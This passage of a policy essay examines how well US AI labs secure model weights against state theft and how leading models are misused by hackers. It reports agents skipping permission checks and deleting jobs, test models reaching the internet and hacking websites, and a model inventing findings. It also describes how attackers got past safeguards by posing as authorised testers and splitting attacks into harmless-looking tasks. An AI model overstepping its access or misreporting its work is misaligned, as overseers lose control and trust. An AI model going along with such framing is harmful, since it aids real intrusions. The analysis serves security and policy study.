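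| SL4 | Standard operations by leading spy agencies | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who enters; parts and software only from extremely reliable sources |

SL4 and SL5 both cover attacks by the most capable spy agencies, but differ in how much priority the agency gives to stealing the model. RAND assumes these agencies can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If a widening gap led Beijing to make stealing American models a top priority, defences that had been good enough would no longer be, even against the same hackers. Beijing might also make the models a top priority because of what they can do, regardless of the size of the gap.

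A top-priority operation to steal a model could last for years. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes spy organisations with more than 1,000 staff. While some hack the network, others might recruit the lab's employees, tamper with its hardware, or learn about the model from the building's power use. RAND confirms that a state with such an organisation pays little for each further operation, so expense alone won't deter it.

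RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker with an even chance of beating each layer would get through two layers 25% of the time, four 6% of the time and eight 0.4% of the time. But an attacker that beat each layer 90% of the time would still get through all eight 43% of the time. Real layers are also less independent than this calculation assumes. An employee with permission to use the weights is already past several of them, and a forgotten copy on a less secure machine lets a thief avoid them all.

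The limit on outgoing data works because weight files are so large. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte file would take 23 days. A thief who used only a tenth of the connection to avoid notice would need more than seven months, by which time a rival seven months behind would have built something as good. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the limit, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and very disruptive to ordinary work. Research also suggests that the size of weight files protects them less than people once thought.

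RAND's scale covers only weights, so these levels don't measure how safe a lab's algorithmic secrets are. RAND chose weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's design, which many more people need to know.

### Where the leading companies stand

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. A company at that level can probably hold off criminals but not the intelligence service of a large, determined state.

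Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' defences, agreed on the record, saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

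Anthropic replied that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security that needs government and industry to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

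Anthropic conceded in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that it cannot stop every attacker. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account on ai.rud.is, the company designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine software flaws nobody else has discovered. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop such attackers today.

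Rosen may have said "not even fully" because insiders were excluded. RAND includes disloyal employees among the threats at SL3. Anthropic has used "sophisticated insider" to mean someone who has, or can request, access to the systems that handle its weights, and such people are the best placed to copy the weights.

Anthropic lists ten protections for its model weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, hardware security keys, and a rule that cloud administrators must log in again every hour. It attached caveats to six of the ten, but in the public version it blacked out the caveats and didn't identify the six. Some of the ten go beyond RAND's SL3, since RAND doesn't require hardware limits on outgoing data until SL4. But RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company with several SL4 protections can still fall short of SL3 if it lacks a basic protection.

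The ratings are rough. RAND says it is difficult and even controversial to judge which real systems meet its levels, and its experts disagreed about the details of SL3. One reviewer might pass a company that another puts just below SL3. But disagreements like these could not raise a company's rating to SL5, and Anthropic's admission supports the main finding that a capable state could probably steal the weights.

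### What SL5 would cost

The cost of SL5 is hard to estimate because some of the equipment it calls for did not exist when RAND described it. One example is a device that would hold a model's weights and let people use the model without ever releasing the weights. Banks already protect cryptographic keys with similar devices, but at the time nobody sold one that could run a frontier model. A developer would also have to rethink how it builds data centres, which would presumably cost less if it planned the security from the start than if it had to convert finished buildings.

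RAND estimated in 2024 that the measures needed to stop the most capable states might take about five years to develop and install, so a company that started at once would be ready in about 2029. RAND also listed urgent steps, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights and keeping every copy on a few closely monitored systems. It thought a company could take most of these steps within about a year. Two and a half years later, two of the leading companies are still at or just below SL3, if the ratings are right.

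A lead is too short to cover those five years. Seven months is less than an eighth of that time, and even two years is only 40%. This supports Aschenbrenner's advice to start security work years before the most dangerous models exist.

Security also slows research, though people disagree about how much. Rosen says better protection would require companies to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can see. At SL5, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights. Others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or impossible.

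Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's report, thinks critics exaggerate the burden. He told AI Frontiers that most work in a lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules. Better software would also let researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. This seems right for weights, but protecting a lab's methods just as well would mean restricting far more people, because researchers use those methods every day.

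Recruitment could also suffer. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, warned that top engineers would rather join a start-up than live in rural North Dakota to work on a secret project. Government background checks can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of the best AI researchers are originally from China. So far, most Chinese-born researchers at American institutions have stayed. If strict vetting protected American secrets but drove many of these researchers away, the US would lose people who could make new discoveries, and some of them would probably take their skills to Chinese labs.

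Whether tight security is worth the slowdown it causes depends on how likely theft would be without it. Suppose it slows a leader by 10% for a year, shortening a 12-month lead to 10.8 months. In Case 1 of the simple model, the leader would keep 10.2 months on average without the added security, so the security is worthwhile only if it cuts the rival's chance of a successful theft from 30% to 11% or less. In Case 2, the leader would otherwise keep only 2.3 months on average, so cutting the rival's chance from 90% to 87% would be enough. Security that slows the leader is therefore much more worthwhile when a determined state is already likely to steal from it.

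### Does a lead buy security?

A leader has more money to spend on security, the best AI for finding its own flaws and, if it is far enough ahead, time to spare. The measures Amodei described in November, along with a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, use all three advantages. Anthropic's restricted computing clusters are a step towards the isolated networks that RAND recommends. Anthropic's decision to replace outside software with its own fits RAND's SL5 rule that software should come only from inside the company or an extremely reliable supplier. Mathur adds that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similarly restricted environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, which RAND's security levels do not cover.

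The 18,000 security issues that Anthropic found and fixed in its own systems are harder to interpret. Each fix removes a flaw that an attacker could have used, but a company that had 18,000 flaws may well have more, and Amodei said the number was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that for a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". He meant that anyone who can reach enough of a system will eventually find a bug in it. If so, Anthropic gains more from reducing how much of its systems attackers can reach than from fixing flaws one at a time.

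As a leading company hires more people, rents more data centres and serves more customers, it tends to give attackers more ways in. In its August report, Anthropic says security is getting harder partly because new computing capacity comes from providers whose own security varies. Contractors add to the problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people who rated Claude's answers had access to Anthropic's models and had been vetted only by the outside companies that employed them.

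AI agents are a newer kind of insider. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, and the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still misses some use of AI on sensitive clusters. A spy who gained control of an agent like this might be able to do much more than delete jobs, and might be harder to notice.

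Researchers' habits can also weaken security. Labs make progress partly because people talk freely, look at each other's code and try ideas without asking permission. Splitting staff into isolated groups would reduce leaks, but it would also prevent conversations that produce some of the ideas that keep a lab ahead. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

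Anthropic also thinks that closing legitimate ways to learn from a model makes theft more attractive. As it checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, rivals have more to gain from stealing the weights. This resembles the argument that chip controls encourage espionage, but it is more awkward for Anthropic because it is closing these routes itself. This suggests that American labs should improve their weight security before, or at least while, they shut out distillers.

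American companies have held the frontier since 2023 but have not got beyond SL3, which suggests that a lead does not produce strong security by itself. One reason their security is not stronger is that each company has domestic competitors close behind. The other is that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. It can keep selling its model after a foreign government has copied it, while the country loses some of its lead. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the country would want.

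A lead gives a country the means to improve its security but doesn't make its companies use them. Anthropic's transfer of staff from building models to safety and security work suggests that it is willing to give up some work on models to be more secure. Customers and investors would find it hard to tell how much more secure the company had become, though, because most of the details have to stay secret.

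### Could anyone keep a superpower out?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it implausible that AI companies could secure their models against a superpower. They think developers should aim to stop terrorists and insiders, which roughly matches RAND's Security Level 3. Their theory of deterrence also relies on rivals being able to penetrate each other's AI projects, so weak lab security is less of a problem for them than for people who want to preserve a long American lead.

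RAND is slightly more hopeful. It said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the government's national security agencies, but it left out measures that would require new scientific research or might turn out to be impossible. Even at SL5, a developer could plausibly claim to stop only most top-priority operations. Some of RAND's experts thought the measures at SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to the most capable states.

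Some of this disagreement may come from people thinking of different models. A company can keep an unreleased model on an isolated network, but a model that millions of customers use has to be online. Nevo says nobody knows how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights. He contrasts this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a device can use a key 100 million times without giving it away. Researchers have already extracted parts of one OpenAI model by sending it queries, but those parts were far from a usable copy.

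A leading country could put its strictest security around its unreleased models, the ones a rival would most like to steal, and accept that its public models are more exposed. But labs also want to use their unreleased models as agents that write code and run experiments, and every connection an agent needs could let the weights leak.

A company can evidently believe for a long time that an AI system is cut off from the internet when it isn't. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. The tests didn't involve any theft of weights, but thezvi doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying its own weights out of the company.

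Anthropic has promised to aim for security above SL3. It plans to complete "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious projects to stop the world's best-resourced attackers, by the time AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. METR's November estimate of a rough doubling at Anthropic suggests the company has little time left. thezvi thinks Anthropic is not close to finishing everything it has promised to do by then, and that even finishing it all would not be enough.

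SL4 would be worth having even if SL5 proved impossible. At SL3, Beijing could try to steal a lab's weights with any of the 100 or more standard operations it can run in a year. At SL4, it would probably have to use one of its few top-priority operations and give up some other target. It might well do that for a model that could speed up its own AI research, but it could not do it for every new model from every American lab. Stolen models go out of date quickly, so having to choose which models to steal would limit how long Beijing could keep up by stealing.

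### What governments have done

Governments have so far done more to regulate developers' security than to help with it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased model weights. Neither law specifies a level of security, and a company could comply with California's by describing protections too weak to stop a foreign government.

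The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. In 2026 the government shared some of what it knew about distillation, which is a separate problem from keeping a foreign spy agency out of a data centre. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also encourages companies to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could check security claims that the public can't, though each is another person with inside access.

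The stronger measures are mostly still proposals. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess their security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and allowing regulators to block them if the risks are unacceptable. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers secure everything they use to build models, test their defences regularly and give a government agency the details on request. A company already spending heavily on security has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same, but a shared rule would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down first.

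Rosen wants the government to give companies specialist help and classified assessments of the threats they face. The assessments would help companies plan their defences against attacks that are missing from published cases. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The Institute for Progress recommends that defence and intelligence agencies help write security guidelines for model weights and build a prototype in a government facility. A working prototype could settle some of the disagreement among RAND's experts, because the government could have its best hackers try to break into it.

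## Whether having the best models invites misuse

Even if nobody could steal a developer's weights, the developer would still have to worry about customers misusing the model. Its options for dealing with misuse depend on whose computers run the model.

### Accounts, stolen copies and free downloads

When someone misuses a model through an account, every request goes to the provider's servers, so the provider can refuse requests, ban the account and warn the victims. In an emergency, it can withdraw the model from everyone. The main difficulty is that the provider often doesn't know who a customer is or what a request is for.

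Someone who steals a model's weights runs the model on their own chips, so the developer can't see their requests or ban them. But if the developer knows about the theft, it can use the original to look for the software flaws that the stolen copy would find, and warn the people who maintain that software.

The developer of an open-weight model makes its most important decision before release, because it can't recall the file afterwards. It can restrict use of the version on its own servers, but anyone it turns away can download the model and run it elsewhere.

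Zhipu took some precautions with GLM-5.3, giving it to selected partners before publishing the weights and adding systems to screen risky requests, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

### What Anthropic has caught

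Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a hostile government using a leading model. In mid-September 2025 the company detected what it says was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into organisations and steal information. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

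The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually, then gave these tasks to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

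At that rate, the same number of people could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and described public information as important discoveries.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It could see only what the group did with Claude, and it inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed and volume of the requests. Outside experts have generally accepted the account, with some reservations. MITRE, which keeps a catalogue of hacking campaigns, attributes this one to a "likely China nexus" group, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note that independent analysts found the tools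 unsophisticated and mostly free, and thought only the coordination and number of attacks were new. Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect that AI companies' warnings about their own models are partly marketing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a wider range of users between December 2025 and August 2026. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole software for a drone's vision system. When security products detected the hackers' tools, AI agents rewrote them until they were no longer detected. Criminals used Claude to steal data and demand money for it. A French-speaking activist working alone broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media organisations.

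The report also covers nine influence operations, most of which seem to have influenced very few people. One commercial network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and attracted little response from real readers. State media that already had listeners and viewers reached the widest audiences.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases don't show how common misuse is. The National (2026) quotes one X user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". Outsiders can't check Anthropic's internal logs, but the company published technical traces of several attacks that other security teams can look for in their own systems.

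Many of the victims were outside the US. One group, apparently based in the Chinese city of Changsha and including two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations around the world, but its members did hands-on hacking only against victims in China. Misuse of an American model can therefore harm any country, including the leader's main rival, so being behind in AI doesn't protect a country from it.

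### Why use a service that can ban you?

The group that used Claude for spying in September 2025 took the risk of letting an American company see part of its operation. The simplest explanation is that Claude was better at the work than the alternatives. Chinese models were months behind at the time, and a few weeks of undetected access to Claude might have been more useful than unlimited use of a weaker model. This is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't know why the group chose Claude.

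Getting banned is also a minor setback for an attacker who can open another account or buy stolen access. Anthropic found that attackers who steal a customer's keys, the codes the customer's software uses to reach an AI model, can make an attack look like the customer's own activity. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and one group of criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks.

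Some criminals want the most advanced model they can get. A Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. It tried more than a dozen routes and failed. But in April, members of an online chat group got into Mythos without permission. Claude's name evidently helped another group attract victims. The group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their account details.

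But most of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and they still did serious damage. The only misuse of the stronger Fable and Mythos models in the report was a case of distillation. Anthropic credits its safeguards for this, and they may well have helped. Attackers also had less opportunity to use the stronger models, because Anthropic gave Mythos only to approved organisations and had to take Fable offline for part of June.

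The published record also exaggerates how much attackers prefer American models, because a provider can report only the misuse it sees. Suppose 30 hacking groups use Claude and 70 run open-weight models on their own machines. If Anthropic catches half of those using Claude and nobody reports the other 70, the public hears of 15 cases, all involving an American model. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) says that the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal use of their products.

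Evidence from the victims' side avoids this bias, and some of it suggests that attackers use Chinese models. According to Lee, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated hacking groups more than double their attacks after the groups began using DeepSeek and other open-source models to scout targets and write malware. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails".

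In July 2026, up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwan's government. They mapped 21 systems, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream, which described the attack, couldn't tell which model the agents were using. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the operation an authorised test, much as the group using Claude had done in 2025.

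### When a free model is good enough

Within two weeks of the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a Claude model released four months earlier.

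In September, Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggested that attackers could now download a model close to Mythos Preview, which had alarmed the company in April. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in 410 attempts to build complete attacks on known flaws in the engine of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. In a separate test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working attack. Building it took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

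*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. When the British and American governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July on 41 flaws in a browser engine, it failed to produce the most serious kind of attack on any of them, while the best closed models succeeded on an average of 20. But a couple of months later, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on flaws in the same engine.

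A better reason for calm is that Anthropic had a newer, stronger model, Mythos 5. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on one hacking test and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On another, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. An attacker with access to Mythos 5 would have had a large advantage over one using the best free model.

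The extra danger from a leader's model depends on how much better it is than the best free model. Suppose attackers could do $10 billion of damage a year with the best free model and $16 billion with the leader's. The leader's model then adds $6 billion a year if attackers get hold of it. Once a free model is just as good, the leader's model adds nothing, but attackers can do $16 billion of damage a year without an account. A smaller gap can therefore give attackers less reason to seek out the leader's model while leaving everyone in more danger.

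Safeguards can prevent only harm that an attacker couldn't do by other means. Anthropic has found that open-weight models typically score between Sonnet and Mythos-class models on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks. Many of the people it has banned for misusing Sonnet could presumably switch to an open-weight model without losing much. A ban would still slow them down some, but if they ran the new model privately, investigators would lose a source of evidence.

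A lead does invite misuse in one respect, because the further a model is ahead of those anyone can download, the more an attacker gains from access to it. But the best of these open-weight models are Chinese, so a lead gained by slowing China's progress would also leave attackers with weaker models to download, unless American companies released comparable ones.

A better model doesn't always get an attacker in. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software. They think AI doesn't yet create a way into well-maintained systems. This may already be changing. Anthropic reports that the Changsha group used AI agents to search for unknown flaws in network equipment, and that one search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

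### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company was worried because the model could find complex flaws, turn them into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete attack.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a conference paper, uses game theory to work out when such a head start helps. In the game, a lab first decides when a defender and an attacker each get a model, and the two then compete with what they have. The defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, not on the level they share. If both get a better model at once, the defender can end up working harder just to stay as safe as before. Getting the model first protects the defender, so the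 lab sets the length of the head start by weighing that protection against the downside of delaying the general release.

Suppose a new model lets anyone who has it find 100 software flaws a week instead of ten. If defenders and attackers get it on the same day, both will find more flaws. If defenders get it 12 weeks early, they can find 1,200 flaws before attackers get it. But if they can fix only 20 a week, they will have fixed 240 by then, leaving 960 for attackers to find.

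AI does seem to find flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and Woodward and Rogoyski think this may be the immediate problem. When Lohn testified in April, AI companies already had a backlog of thousands of newly discovered flaws. eWeek reports that Zhipu published a list of 2,436 more in August, in 269 open-source projects.

A fix protects only the people who install it. The weaknesses AI companies found in encryption, for example, will remain dangerous until operators upgrade. Criminals watch for new fixes and race to attack anyone who hasn't installed them. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites research on organisations with old systems and little money, which face stronger attackers but can't use AI defences. A hospital in that position might gain little from a large company's early access unless someone also paid to update the hospital's computers.

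Early access can still work well when the fix is quick. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, found a critical one in SQLite, a widely used database. Only attackers knew about the flaw at the time, and Google got it fixed before they used it.

Defenders' head start can last only as long as the lead, and this lead was short. By mid-June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 was finding flaws about as well in some targeted tests, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. GLM-5.3 followed in August and came close to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. If the best free models had been a year behind, the defenders in Project Glasswing could have had several more months to get their fixes installed. This is the strongest argument that a lead reduces harm from misuse, but it applies only if the leader gives defenders early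 access and they can keep up with the repairs.

### The access order of June 2026

The US government went further than Anthropic had and tried to restrict access to the company's best models by nationality. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos or Fable to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the US. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the department gave only undefined national security concerns as its reason at the time.

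Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The speed of the shutdown shows how much control a provider keeps over a model it hasn't published. But attackers had another option the next day, when Zhipu released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download for free. Neither government could have withdrawn it afterwards.

The department soon narrowed the order. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Foreign customers got Fable back on July 1, with tighter safeguards. The government had shown that it could restrict a running AI model as it restricts chip exports, and it has kept that power. Woodward and Rogoyski add that other leading developers have reportedly agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

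Part of the harm fell on American allies, whose businesses and government agencies lost access without warning, usually with no right to compensation. Some companies had to stop work in the middle of a task. Defenders lost the models too. By the reasoning of *The Oracle's Gambit*, cutting off defenders is harmful if attackers can use a free model that is nearly as good, because it removes the gap in capability that protects the defenders. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, so it probably did little long-term damage to defenders' security.

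It may have done more damage to their trust. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The US kept the power to deny other countries GPS, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Few countries could afford to do the same with frontier AI. The rest could keep a downloaded Chinese model as a backup, since nobody can switch it off. But it would fall behind within months, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next one.
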